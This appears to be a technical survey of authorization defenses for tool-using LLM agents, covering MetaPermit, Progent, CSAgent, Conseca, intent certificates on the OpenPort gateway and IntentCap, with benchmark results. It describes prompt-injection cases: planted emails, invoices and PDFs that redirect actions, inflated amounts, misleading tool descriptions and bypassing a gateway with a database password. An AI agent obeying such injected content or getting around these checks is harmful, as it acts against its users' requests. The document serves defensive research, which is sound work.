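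If the software can't read the model's answer, it marks the goal as incomprehensible, the risk as high, and the tool and arguments as misaligned, so rule 2 denies the call. When MetaPermit denies a call, it explains why, and the agent can try again with Maya's address. In 70 attack cases chosen because they led to denials, agents completed 60% of the users' tasks with this explanation and 50% without it.

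### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

Most of the tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while attackers hide instructions in the data they read. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built a harder benchmark and ran Progent on it. The other results in this table come from each system's own designers, and the arrows show the change when the defense is switched on:

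| Design | Test | Agent's model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | 20 computer tasks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | No rate given | 70% → 60% (no attack) |
| Progent | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent | AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% (no attack) |
| CSAgent | AgentDojo | DeepSeek-V3 | 47.2% → 2.0% | 53.8% → 35.5% (under attack) |
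| MetaPermit | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Qwen3-235B | 26.5% → 0.0% | 62.4% → 50.1% (under attack) |

The evidence for Conseca's security comes from a single planted email, which told the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems. An agent with no policy forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorize email. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. A fixed policy that blocked only deletion completed about as many tasks as Conseca (12.2 out of 20, against 12.0) but didn't stop the forwarding. The test shows that the idea can work, but one email isn't enough to estimate how often it would fail.

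Progent's 1.0% attack success rate comes from a test in which Shi and colleagues automatically approved every policy expansion to simulate a careless user. The first policy, without updates, cut successful attacks to 2.5%. When a human reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was 0%, but the test assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject a malicious address. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which makes careful review more plausible. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of tools the task needed.

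Progent is much less useful on AgentDyn. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, compared with all 60 of AgentDyn's. AgentDyn's tasks also involve more tools and include legitimate instructions in outside content, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in. Progent's model often assigned the wrong permissions when there were many tools, and the errors accumulated until the policy blocked almost everything useful. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop was smaller, from 51.7% to 25.0% of tasks. DRIFT, a competing defense created by some of the same researchers as AgentDyn, also did poorly, completing 30% of tasks with GPT-4o.

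MetaPermit has a similar problem that its average doesn't show. With Qwen3-235B, it completed 9% to 19% of tasks under attack in each of AgentDyn's three groups, compared with 45% to 69% for the undefended agent. One likely reason is that it instructs the model to mark arguments as misaligned if they appear only in tool results and the request doesn't need them. This makes sense for an attacker's address, but in an open-ended task many legitimate details also come from tool results, and the model has to judge which ones are necessary.

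Its perfect security score also depends on the model. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1.5% of attacks succeeded overall and 5.8% in banking. With MiniMax-M2.7, the benchmark counted six successes out of 7,545 attacks, but Ma and colleagues checked them and found that no malicious call had run.

Ma and colleagues also compared MetaPermit with a guard model that only answers "permit" or "deny". On a sample of cases with Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit completed 29.3% of tasks and the guard completed 12.8%, with almost no successful attacks in either case. The researchers say that only the output format differs, but their published prompts differ too. MetaPermit's prompt includes a warning that tool results may contain injected instructions and guidance on how to judge arguments, while the guard's prompt is a few general lines, so some of the benefit may come from the better prompt.

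CSAgent reports stopping more than 99.36% of attacks. That figure comes from a geometric mean success rate of 0.64% across AgentDojo and two other benchmarks, on which 0.11% and 1.21% of attacks succeeded. The ordinary mean is 1.1%. The attacks on those two other benchmarks were also simpler, since Gong and colleagues only paired users' requests with actions that didn't match them. The reported loss of completed tasks on AgentDojo may be overstated, because Gong and colleagues ended a task at the first denial, where a real user could have stepped in.

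Running costs depend on how often the model has to work:

- **Conseca** needs the model to write one policy per task, which Tsai and Bagdasarian say can take seconds.
- **Progent** may need the model again after each tool call. Gong and colleagues, citing Shi and colleagues, give a 1.94-fold slowdown and 1.61 times additional token use on AgentDojo.
- **CSAgent** needs one extra model call per task, which runs while the agent starts planning. It added 48% to the running time on AgentDojo and less than 5% on the other two benchmarks. Token use rose by 34% on AgentDojo, but by 200% on AgentBench, where tasks are short.
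- **MetaPermit** needs the model to label every new tool call. Ma and colleagues give no figures for time or tokens, but they list reducing both delay and cost as future work.

Gong and colleagues report an average slowdown of 6.83% for CSAgent. This can't be an ordinary mean, because the AgentDojo result would make that at least 16%.

### When a fixed rule gives the wrong answer

All four designs apply their rules as predictably as Cedar does, but the policy or the labels still come from a model.

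Ma and colleagues tested consistency by running 50 authorization queries 20 times each with identical inputs. All five labels stayed the same across the 20 runs for only 6% of the queries. Verdicts varied less, because different labels can lead to the same verdict under the rules. Even so, MetaPermit's verdict was the same in all 20 runs for only 42% of the queries, compared with 32% for the simpler guard.

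A consistent policy can also be wrong. In Conseca's published example of a policy for answering urgent work email, the stated reason is that the recipient must be on the work email list, but the rule only checks that the address contains "@work.com". It would accept a company address that isn't on the list, or a longer address at another domain that contains those characters. A user who approved the policy after reading the reason would expect a stricter check than the software enforces.

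Research on ordinary access rules suggests that such mistakes are common. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested policies that a model wrote directly from plain-language requirements. The model left out the required condition in 60% of the policies where access should have depended on who owned a record, and in 44% of those where it should have depended on the record's status. In one kind of error, a rule for "the assigned nurse" became a rule for every nurse. In Alice's case, the equivalent would be a rule that lets the agent send the forecast to any employee. Some policies passed all the automatic syntax checks but enforced nothing.

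Gong and colleagues prove that CSAgent never executes an unsafe operation, but they define a conditional function as safe if it satisfies its policy, so the proof would also hold for a policy that omitted the check on attachments. They acknowledge elsewhere that fully correct and complete policies are unrealistic. Ma and colleagues similarly call MetaPermit's guarantee "architectural rather than semantic", because the rules can't verify that the labels are true.

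Restricting what the model reads, as Conseca does, makes manipulation harder. Ma and colleagues say that retrieved content cannot affect two of MetaPermit's labels, because those depend only on the user's request. But the version they tested did not enforce this separation, because one model assigned all five labels together and could see earlier tool results. When they gave it malicious calls along with text designed to manipulate the labels, those two labels changed to more permissive values in 2.1% and 1.1% of cases, though some of that may be random variation.

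The same test also supports MetaPermit. The manipulation changed the risk label in 16.8% of cases, but none of the 95 malicious calls got through, because the labels for the tool or the arguments still blocked them. An attacker has to corrupt several labels at once. With only 95 calls, though, a true failure rate of up to about 3% is still plausible.

Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca, like Omnigent's intent check, judges each action without regard to earlier ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Conseca's agent still reads untrusted text, so an attacker could steer it through a series of steps that the policy allows individually. Zhou and Zhang write that a restriction has to keep its meaning as it passes between systems, which is a problem when software turns a policy into a credential.

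It is therefore important to test the policies and labels, and some are easier to test than others. Developers can review CSAgent's policies once for all users, although Gong and colleagues' Android apps averaged 150 policies each. MetaPermit's five attributes have only 96 possible combinations, so a person could check the verdict for every one. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system for agents, recommends having independent people write test scenarios and deliberately changing the rules to see whether the tests detect the changes.

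Checking a model's judgments also requires correct answers to compare them with, and people make mistakes when they supply those answers. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a model decided which permissions workplace tasks needed, and its answers matched human labels on 97.1% of 688 decisions. But those decisions covered only 60 tasks, so the 20 disagreements could have affected up to a third of the tasks. Reviewers concluded that the human was wrong in 10 of the disagreements.

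## An intent certificate for each request

Unlike MetaPermit, which labels a call's arguments as aligned or misaligned, an intent certificate records in advance which arguments the request would justify. It is a short-lived record of one request, listing the kinds of action the request calls for, the data it concerns and limits such as a maximum amount. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, by Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang, proposes checking every tool call against both the certificate and the agent's static permissions. A language model may write the certificate and get it wrong, so the certificate can remove permissions but never add them.

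Suppose a finance agent can list, create, delete and export transactions, because the company uses it for all four. An employee asks it to create a reimbursement for a $23.50 lunch. The agent proposes an entry for $2,350, perhaps because it dropped the decimal point. Its static permissions allow the entry, and the employee did ask for a reimbursement, so only a check on the amount can catch the error.

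### The gateway underneath

The design builds on OpenPort, a gateway between agents and a company's application. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume in *OpenPort Protocol* that agents can reach the application only through this gateway. They also assume that an agent may choose the wrong tool, fill in the wrong arguments or repeat a request, with or without an attacker.

Each agent has a set of scopes, which are static permissions such as "read transactions", and each tool lists the scopes it requires. An agent a can see a tool t only if it holds all of those scopes and no company policy hides the tool:

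```
Visible_static(a) = { t : ReqScopes(t) ⊆ Scopes(a) and PolicyAllows(a, t) }
```

Each tool also has a risk tier. Reading is usually low risk, reversible changes are medium, and bulk exports and destructive changes are high.

When an agent asks for a change, OpenPort by default only stores a draft, which a person approves or rejects. The company can let some changes run without approval, preferably for a limited time. For a high-risk change, the gateway can also require a preflight, which works out the change's effect before it is made. The gateway then computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the tool, the arguments and that effect. If the agent previews deleting transaction 123 but then submits a deletion of transaction 124, the hash no longer matches and the gateway rejects the request. An optional check catches records that changed while a draft was waiting for approval.

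None of these controls depends on what the user asked for, so an agent writing a summary still sees the export and delete tools and can send drafts nobody requested to the reviewer.

### From a message to a certificate

The certificate comes from the user's own message, so attachments, web pages and tool results can't widen it. If an employee asks for a summary of an invoice, and the invoice contains an instruction to export all transactions, the certificate still covers only reading and summarizing.

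Zhu and Wang don't try to recover what the user privately meant. They start from the stated intent, which they call expressed intent, and a program interprets it. The program can be a set of fixed rules, a language model or a mixture. The part of the interpretation that static permissions also cover is the "authorized intent", their term for the grant. With some made-up values, the certificate for the lunch might be:

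```
id:            cert-041
request hash:  fingerprint of the employee's message
classes:       create
resources:     reimbursements dated yesterday
effects:       one entry, amount at most 23.50 + ε
confidence:    0.95
review mode:   draft
expires:       in ten minutes
source:        language model
audit digest:  fingerprint for the log
```

The ε is a small tolerance on the amount. The request hash ties the certificate to one message, so the agent can't use it for a different request. The audit digest lets an investigator match the certificate to later log entries without storing the employee's words in the log.

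There are ten intent classes: read, summarize, transform, create, update, delete, export, delegate, admin and unknown. The list is fixed, as in purpose-based access control, but a certificate also adds limits for the particular request and soon expires.

The gateway keeps the certificate on its own server and later calls refer to it by its identifier, so the agent can't edit the limits. The gateway also ties the certificate to the agent's credentials, so an agent with a different key can't use it. In the design, certificates expire after a set time, after a number of turns in the conversation, or once the action is complete. The tested version uses only the time limit, so an agent might be able to submit a second lunch under a certificate whose action is already complete.

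Online payments use something similar to an intent certificate. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) describes the Agent Payments Protocol, in which an agent carries a mandate, a signed token with a narrow scope and an expiry time. The signature protects the mandate against tampering, but it can't show that the buyer wanted a particular purchase. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "intent gap" because a signed token proves that the holder of a key delegated authority, but not that a human intended the specific action that followed. Intent certificates have the same gap, since the hash shows which message a certificate came from but not whether the program interpreted that message correctly.

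A request with several steps may need several certificates. If the employee asks the agent to find duplicate transactions, show them and delete whichever one the employee approves, the first certificate covers only reading. The gateway issues a certificate for the deletion after the employee picks a transaction. This partly solves the problem Conseca had with requests whose details depend on data the policy writer can't see, but it requires asking the user another question.

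### Checking the entry for 2,350

Before the agent plans anything, the gateway takes the list of tools that the static permissions allow and removes those the certificate doesn't call for. For the lunch request, it keeps the create tool and removes delete and export. If the agent then reads text with instructions to export records, it can't see the export tool. If it tries to call that tool anyway, the gateway refuses.

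Hiding tools does nothing about the $2,350, because create is the right tool. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, makes the general point that common agent frameworks confuse giving an agent a tool with authorizing what the agent does with it. The gateway therefore also checks each call. Let C be the certificate, t the tool, x the arguments and e the effect that the gateway predicts. The call has to satisfy:

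```
Consistent(C, t, x, e) =
      Class(t) ⊆ I⁺            the request covers every class of action the tool performs
  and Class(t) ∩ I⁻ = ∅        the request rules out none of them
  and B_R(x)                   the arguments stay within the resource limits
  and B_E(e)                   the predicted effect stays within the effect limits
  and ReviewOk(C, t, x, e)     the review is strict enough for the risk and confidence
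```

The certificate allows the classes in I⁺ and forbids those in I⁻. The proposed entry belongs to the right class and has the right type and date, so it passes the first three conditions. It fails the fourth because 2,350 is greater than 23.50 + ε, and failing any one condition makes the call inconsistent.

The gateway predicts a call's effect from the tool's description, the arguments or a preflight. This is easy for a tool that creates one entry with one amount, but harder if creating the entry also triggers a payment, because the gateway has to know about the payment. If the gateway can't put a limit on the effect, it must not execute the call immediately.

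A certificate's review mode can take one of six values, which correspond to six things that can happen to a call:

| Outcome | What the gateway does | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Refuses the call | Static permissions don't cover it |
| Clarify | Asks the user what they want | The interpretation has low confidence |
| Confirm | Waits for explicit confirmation of the effect | The action is high risk |
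| Preflight | Works out the effect first and ties execution to it | The action is high risk, or confidence is only moderate |
| Draft | Stores the change for review | Confidence is only moderate |
| Allow | Executes the call | Confidence is high and risk is low |

The gateway combines the certificate's mode with OpenPort's own risk rules, so a model can't exempt an export from review by marking it "allow".

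The gateway doesn't execute the entry for $2,350. In the published procedure, it turns an inconsistent call into a draft if drafting is safe and otherwise denies the call. It records the mismatch as the reason for the draft, which should help a reviewer notice that the employee wrote 23.50.

### Two guarantees

The complete rule for agent a, request u, tool t and arguments x has three parts:

```
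Allow(a, u, t, x) = Allow_static(a, t, x) and Valid(C) and Consistent(C, t, x, e)
```

A certificate is valid if its hash matches the request, it has not expired, and either its confidence is high enough or its review mode is restrictive.

The narrowing-only rule follows directly. Suppose the gateway allows a call. All three parts must then be true, so Allow_static(a, t, x) is true, which means that static permissions cover the call. The proof uses nothing about the content of the certificate. It therefore holds if the model misread the request, and even if an attacker dictated every field. The list of tools works in the same way. The gateway starts with the static list and only removes items:

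```
Visible(a, u) ⊆ Visible_static(a)
```

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves the same property differently. Whoever starts a session declares its intent in advance, and the system checks at that point that the agent's permissions cover all the declared resources and types of action. Any action that fits the intent must then fit the permissions. A check made only at the start would miss permissions that an administrator revokes later, whereas Zhu and Wang check static permissions on every call.

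Both proofs hold only if every action goes through the check. If the finance assistant also has a database password, it can bypass the gateway, and the proofs no longer apply.

Even when it applies, this guarantee is modest, because a gateway that ignored the certificates would also satisfy it. If the model writes a certificate that is far too broad, the agent still has at most its static permissions, as it would have had without certificates. For the finance assistant, those permissions include proposing an export of every transaction.

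The employee cares more about whether the agent stays within the request. Write Request(u) for the set of calls that the request really justifies. The two guarantees are then:

```
Allowed calls ⊆ Static permissions       follows from the construction
Allowed calls ⊆ Request(u)               also needs a faithful certificate

and sound effect estimates
```

A faithful certificate has limits no wider than the request. If a model writes a limit of 2,350 in the certificate, the wrong entry passes the check on the amount. A sound estimate covers a call's whole effect. If the gateway's estimate omits the payment that the create tool also sends, the gateway may approve that payment without examining it.

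The agent also has to use a certificate, which the published procedure does not require. To remain compatible with existing software, the procedure shows an agent without a certificate every tool its static permissions allow, and turns the agent's actions into drafts. The first guarantee still holds, but nothing ties the agent to the request. A company that relies on the second guarantee would have to require certificates.

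*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that nobody should describe intent as "verified". A system can predict whether a tool call will exceed a budget and later confirm whether it did, but no later event settles whether the call matched the user's intent. The paper recommends reporting a pass or fail for the rules and a separate estimate of how well the action fits the intent. This slightly overstates the contrast, since users do complain when an agent does the wrong thing, but the gateway has to decide before they can complain. One part of a request can also be certain while another is uncertain. For example, the employee's message gives the amount, $23.50, but may not make clear which of two expense accounts to use.

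### Tests with correct certificates

Most of the tests use invented financial records and tasks written for them. The largest has 176 tasks, of which 102 are legitimate and 74 are attacks or ambiguous requests. A fixed program acted as the agent, and people wrote the correct certificate for each task, so the test measures how well certificates are enforced but not how well requests are interpreted.

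The main measure, a combined exposure indicator, counts an attack or ambiguous task as a failure if the gateway shows the agent a tool the request doesn't justify, accepts an unjustified draft or lets an unjustified action through. The failure rate was 1 with OpenPort alone and 0 with the certificates.

That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because showing an unneeded tool counts as a failure, so a gateway that never hides tools for a particular request is almost certain to fail. No unsafe action executed in either condition, because OpenPort had already turned the risky changes into drafts. The improvement was that the agent could see and propose less, with its list of tools shrinking by an average of 76%.

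With OpenPort alone, all 102 legitimate tasks ended in a completed action or a usable draft. With certificates, 88 did, and the other 14 led to a question for the user. Some of the requests were deliberately vague, such as "clean up duplicates", so a question may have been the better response. In both conditions, 44 tasks finished without any review. The checks took a median of less than a fifth of a millisecond on a local machine.

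A smaller test of 12 tasks shows why the gateway both hides tools and checks calls. Seven of the tasks were attacks or ambiguous requests. When the gateway only hid tools, two of the seven led to an unsafe execution. When it only checked calls, none did, but across the 12 tasks it showed the agent an unneeded high-risk tool 33 times. With both controls, there were no unsafe executions and no such exposures.

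Zhu and Wang also adapted 25 tasks from AgentDojo and three other public benchmarks. With correct certificates, the exposure indicator again fell from 1 to 0, and every legitimate task still produced a usable result. This test is a little more independent, since other researchers devised the original patterns. But Zhu and Wang mapped the tasks onto OpenPort by hand and didn't run the benchmarks' own simulators.

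As with software tests, small task sets like these can show that the program follows its rules in the cases tried, and they can reveal a bug or a type of failure, but they can't be used to estimate how often the system would fail in a real company. The same people wrote the rules and most of the tasks, so a problem they never thought of is likely to be missing from both.

### Models recognize the request but lose its limits

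In a separate test, three language models wrote certificates for 55 requests each. The table shows how often each model got a field right, and how often it marked a high-risk request for immediate execution:

| Model | Class of request | Resource limits | Effect limits | High-risk requests marked "allow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 58% | 91% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73% | 18% | 78% | 43% |
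| Qwen3-Next-80B | 78% | 18% | 78% | 0% |

All three were much better at identifying the broad class of a request than the exact resources it covered. Llama, for example, got the class right for 40 of the 55 requests but the resource limits right for only 10. The sample is small, but that gap is far too large to be chance. So a certificate can correctly record that the user wants to delete something without correctly recording which resources they want to delete.

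The finding is well supported only for resources. Zhu and Wang extend it to effect limits, such as the maximum amount in the lunch example, but in their figures every model did at least as well on effect limits as on the class of request. Missing amounts did cause trouble in later trials, however.

The last column shows why the gateway can't leave the review mode to the model. GPT-OSS-120B was the best of the three at extracting limits, yet it marked 86% of high-risk requests for immediate execution.

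A rule-based program had the opposite strengths. On the 176 tasks, it identified the class correctly in 68% of cases and the resource limits in 90%. Software that looks for a date or a transaction number finds it reliably when users phrase requests as the programmer expected, and here the same researchers wrote both the rules and the requests. The rule-based certificates also reduced the exposure indicator to 0, even though about a third had the wrong class. This can happen because some errors make a certificate too narrow or don't affect the decision.

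Other experiments also found that models get permissions right more often in general terms than in detail. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, one model agreed with human labels on 97.1% of individual permissions but matched the complete set for only 68.3% of tasks. In the other 19 of the 60 tasks, the model and the labels disagreed on at least one permission. After reviewers corrected the labels, the model matched the complete set for 85.0% of tasks.

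The model that left out ownership and status conditions in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* also had trouble writing prohibitions. In 62.5% of the policies that should have denied something, the model set the default to "no" without writing a rule that denied the action. The default blocks the action only if no rule permits it.

The percentages for certificates will probably improve. All three models tested are older ones with downloadable weights, and Zhu and Wang had to drop three others because of rate limits or malformed output. A better model would make the second guarantee more credible, but that guarantee would still depend on the model.

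### When models write the certificates and plan the actions

Hiding tools also has a limited effect on how models behave. Given 54 attack tasks, the three models proposed something unsafe in 50% to 93% of cases with the full list of tools and in 44% to 70% with the shorter list. A model that sees only a reading tool can still try to read too much, and one that sees only the create tool can still enter too large an amount.

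The most realistic test combined all the steps. A model wrote the certificate, the model then proposed a tool call, and the call went through the real gateway. There were 34 tasks, and each of the three models attempted every task three times, which makes 306 trials:

| Outcome | Attack or ambiguous trials | Legitimate trials |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 198 | 108 |
| Unsafe execution | 0 | Not applicable |
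| Unsafe draft | 40 | Not applicable |
| Finished without review | Not applicable | 0 |
| Usable draft | Not applicable | 36 |

No unsafe actions were executed, but this seems to be mostly because OpenPort makes drafts. In 16 of the 40 unsafe cases, the certificate's review mode was "allow", and the gateway still produced only a draft. No legitimate action executed directly either. A gateway that turned every change into a draft without considering intent would also have had no unsafe executions. The trials therefore can't show whether certificates would separate good actions from bad ones in a system that acts without review.

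The 198 trials also provide weaker evidence than 198 independent attacks would. They come from 22 tasks run nine times each, and several of those tasks are the same attack on different account ledgers. Even if the 22 tasks were an independent random sample of real attacks, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13%.

In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, an attack inflated the amount of a new entry, as in the lunch example. In the other 16, a misleading tool description led the agent to create something when the tool's real purpose was destructive. The paper is inconsistent about how many of the 40 certificates contained no limits. Its text gives 24, but its table of failures lists 15 with no enforceable limits and 9 with limits that were too weak, all in the inflated-amount group. The table is more detailed, so 15 is the better figure. In those 15 cases, the gateway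 had no limit to check the amount against.

The inflated amount therefore best illustrates why certificates are needed, but it is also the attack that most often got past them. A test on 12 of the tasks adapted from public benchmarks showed the same pattern. All three trials with an inflated amount produced an unsafe draft, as did two of the three with a misleading tool. None of the other 18 attack or ambiguous trials did.

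An unsafe draft has not yet done any harm, but a tired reviewer might approve it. When the gateway catches a mismatch, it can attach the reason to the draft. In these 40 cases it missed the mismatch, so a draft for $2,350 would look much like any other reimbursement. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that human review can fail and want reviewers to see a clear preview with its context.

Malformed calls stopped more legitimate work than refusals based on intent did. Of the 72 legitimate trials that produced nothing usable, 67 failed because the agent wrote the call or its arguments in a form the gateway couldn't process. Four ended with a question, and one involved an unknown type of action. Many of these failures look like ordinary engineering problems that a clearer tool description or another attempt might fix.

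Llama had the fewest unsafe drafts, 6 out of 66, compared with 16 for GPT-OSS and 18 for Qwen. It also produced usable drafts in half of its legitimate trials, twice the rate of the others. But in the earlier test of certificate writing, it was no better than the others on any field, except that it marked fewer high-risk requests for immediate execution than GPT-OSS did. Accuracy on individual fields may therefore be a poor guide to the safety of the whole system, though the tasks differed and the samples were small. Llama was also much slower. Its slowest 5% of trials took about 50 seconds or longer, compared with about 10 seconds or longer for the other two models. The models must account for almost all of that time, since the gateway's own checks take about a millisecond at most.

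### Making the limits exact

Models often write the same limit in different ways. One certificate may have a field called "amount" where another has "limit", and a third may leave it out. A normalizer is a program that converts such fields into a standard form, so that the gateway can compare them with the call. Zhu and Wang estimated what a normalizer would do by applying stricter rules to the records of the 306 trials:

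| Rule | Unsafe drafts, out of 198 | Usable results, out of 108 legitimate trials |
|---|---|---|
| Original certificates | 40 (20%) | 36 (33%) |
| Server overrides the review mode | 40 (20%) | 36 (33%) |
| Certificate must contain standard limits | 15 (8%) | 15 (14%) |
| Standard limits also applied to the call | 0 (0%) | 15 (14%) |

Overriding the review mode made no difference, because the gateway had already turned all 40 actions into drafts. Requiring standard limits removed most of the unsafe drafts but also more than half of the legitimate ones, because many legitimate drafts came from certificates that were rejected for having nonstandard fields. Applying those limits to the call then removed the remaining unsafe drafts without removing any more legitimate ones.

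That suggests repairing the certificate instead of rejecting the request. If the amount is missing, the gateway could prompt the model to try again or prompt the employee to confirm it. Zhu and Wang recommend both, but they only rescored old records, so the models had no chance to correct anything. MetaPermit's agents completed more tasks when they received an explanation for a denial, which is some reason to expect another attempt to help here too.

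A later design uses ordinary software for more of the work that must be exact. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a small model writes an "intent contract" that lists the action and the expected recipient, date, file path and similar details. Fixed rules then parse the dates, compare lists of participants regardless of order and drop any field that the chosen tool doesn't use. A directory with 15 entries and 77 aliases translates phrases such as "my manager" into an address. If a phrase isn't in the directory, the system blocks the call or asks the user, unless the request contains the exact value.

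This fits the evidence that fixed rules can find resource limits that models miss. It also means somebody has to maintain the directory by hand. When an employee gets a new manager, emails meant for the manager will go to the wrong person and still pass the check until someone updates the directory.

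## Deciding which source may fill in each part of an action

An intent certificate draws only on the user's message, but many tasks need values the user has never seen. IntentCap, a research design from September 2026, lets several sources contribute to an action and specifies which parts each source may fill in.

In its example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open an issue in a named repository. A repository is a project's store of code and files, and an issue is an entry in the project's list of bugs and tasks. With made-up names, the request might be "Extract the tables from q1.pdf and q2.pdf and open an issue with them in acme/reports." The table values have to come from the PDFs, since the agent's job is to find them there. But the user named the repository, so nothing in a PDF should change which repository the agent uses.

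### One tool, two repositories

Suppose q2.pdf contains a line saying that its tables belong in acme-data/reports, and the agent opens the issue there. As with Alice's two emails, the right and wrong actions use the same tools, so a list of allowed tools can't block the wrong action without also blocking the right one.

Many agents have little more than such a list. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. By default, all three limit which tools an agent gets, but none checks whether the values in a call are authorized. Developers can add that check. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default code ran a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account.

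Distrusting the whole call because part of it came from a PDF doesn't work either. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* for monitors that give each tool a single label, strict or lenient. A strict label blocks a call if any argument comes from an untrusted source. The text of the issue comes from the PDFs, so a strict label blocks the call even when the repository is correct, while a lenient label allows it even when the repository is wrong.

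That proof doesn't cover rules about individual arguments. Progent, for example, could require the repository to be acme/reports. But it can't list the table values in advance, so it must either allow any issue text or guess what the text will contain. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) compares Progent with its own system, which checks where sensitive values come from. Without attacks, GPT-4o agents completed 68% of AgentDojo's tasks under Progent and 78% under AgentCap. Progent's generated rules often blocked legitimate values that its model hadn't predicted.

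The agent can pick the wrong repository even without an attacker. For example, q2.pdf might correctly give the location of an earlier published edition of the tables, and the agent might use that location as the destination. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a similar mistake, in which the user asks the agent to email "my manager" and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The paper tests 50 cases in which a wrong value comes from trusted internal material. A check based only on whether the source was trusted allowed all 50. IntentFlow, the paper's system, blocked all 50 because it also compared each value with the user's request.

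### Four sources and a lease

IntentCap divides an action into fields and gives each field an owner. There are four possible owners, and for the PDF task the division would look roughly like this:

| Source | Fields it owns | In the PDF task |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | The goal, the data to use and the destination | Two PDFs and acme/reports |
| Workflow instructions | The method | Extract the tables before opening the issue |
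| Tool schemas | The form of a call | The issue tool takes a repository, a title and a body |
| Runtime environment | Facts about the current run | Where the two files are stored |

Workflow instructions are reusable directions, such as a file that explains how to extract tables. A tool schema describes a tool's arguments. All four sources are needed, because the user doesn't know what form the issue tool's arguments must take and the schema doesn't specify which repository this user wants.

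No source can fill in a field assigned to another. A default repository mentioned in the reusable directions has no effect, because those directions aren't allowed to set the destination. The text of the PDFs can supply the content of the issue, but it can't determine where the issue goes or what else the agent may access.

A language model uses these sources to propose a lease, which is a short-lived permission for the task. In a simplified format, it might be:

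```
read:        q1.pdf, q2.pdf       from the user's request
tool:        create_issue         form taken from the tool schema
repository:  acme/reports         from the user's request
body:        tables               content taken from the two PDFs
expires:     when the task ends
```

Like a certificate, a lease can only narrow the agent's permissions. A fixed program checks the lease before any action takes effect, and controls in the tools and the operating system then enforce it.

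### Checking the repository name

For a field that the user owns, the checker requires a matching span, meaning a stretch of the user's request that contains the proposed value. The model might propose the repository in three ways:

| Proposed repository | Where the model says it found the name | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| acme/reports | The user's request | Accept | The request contains the name |
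| acme-data/reports | q2.pdf | Reject | A PDF can't fill in this field |
| acme-data/reports | The user's request | Reject | The request doesn't contain the name |

Hidden text in the PDF might get the model to misreport where it found the name, but that doesn't help the attacker, because the checker searches the request itself. If the lease is correct but the agent later tries to open an issue in acme-data/reports, the call also fails because it is outside the lease.

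The PDFs are allowed to supply the table values, so those values need no matching span. The checker therefore can't verify them, and a doctored PDF could put false figures in the right repository. IntentFlow has the same gap. In tests that supplied the correct intent, it blocked all 134 attacks on arguments such as recipients and file paths, but 24 of 32 attacks on message text and similar content succeeded.

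A matching span shows that the user wrote a name, but not what they wanted done with it. For example, the phrase "in acme/reports, not acme/archive" contains both names, although the user excluded the second. IntentFlow accepts any value that appears in the request, so a file the user mentioned only as something to read could pass as the file to write.

Exact matching can also be too strict. A user who writes "our reports repository" has made a clear request without giving the repository's exact name. In the IntentFlow study, a check that required every value to appear word for word in the request rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks because they referred to a person or an online service by a familiar name. IntentFlow looked these names up in its directories and allowed all 50 tasks.

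The directories don't cover everything, though. In a separate test with 30 legitimate requests to databases and other services, IntentFlow let through 14 when it blocked unresolved addresses and 28 when it asked the user about them, assuming that the user always answered correctly.

### Results on recorded events

In IntentCap's main evaluation, the checker judged actions from earlier recordings, with no agent running. It accepted no unsafe actions in 3,746 replayed events and covered all 3,813 benign reference actions. When the researchers treated all sources as one trusted context, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events, or 94%.

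The 94% shows that the checker's success in this test depends mostly on keeping the sources separate. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary agents go wrong. If the test events are mostly violations of the boundaries between sources, a checker that doesn't enforce those boundaries will miss most of them.

If the 3,746 events were independent samples of real attacks, zero failures would put the true failure rate below about 0.1%. Events that share a task or a type of attack are weaker evidence than independent ones, as with the certificate trials.

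ToolFence, a similar design tested with running agents, gives a less extreme result. It ties each sensitive argument either to an exact value from the request or to a source that the task allows. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, removed only these ties. On Agent Security Bench with Llama-3.3-70B, successful attacks rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, compared with 45.4% for an agent with no defense. The share of tasks completed under attack hardly changed. Checking arguments therefore seems to matter a lot, although ToolFence's other controls also stopped many attacks.

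### What an agent does after a refusal

A replay can't show what the agent would have done after the checker refused an action, because it uses a recording of a run in which nothing was refused. If IntentCap refuses acme-data/reports, the agent might correct the name, give up or try to reach the same repository through another tool.

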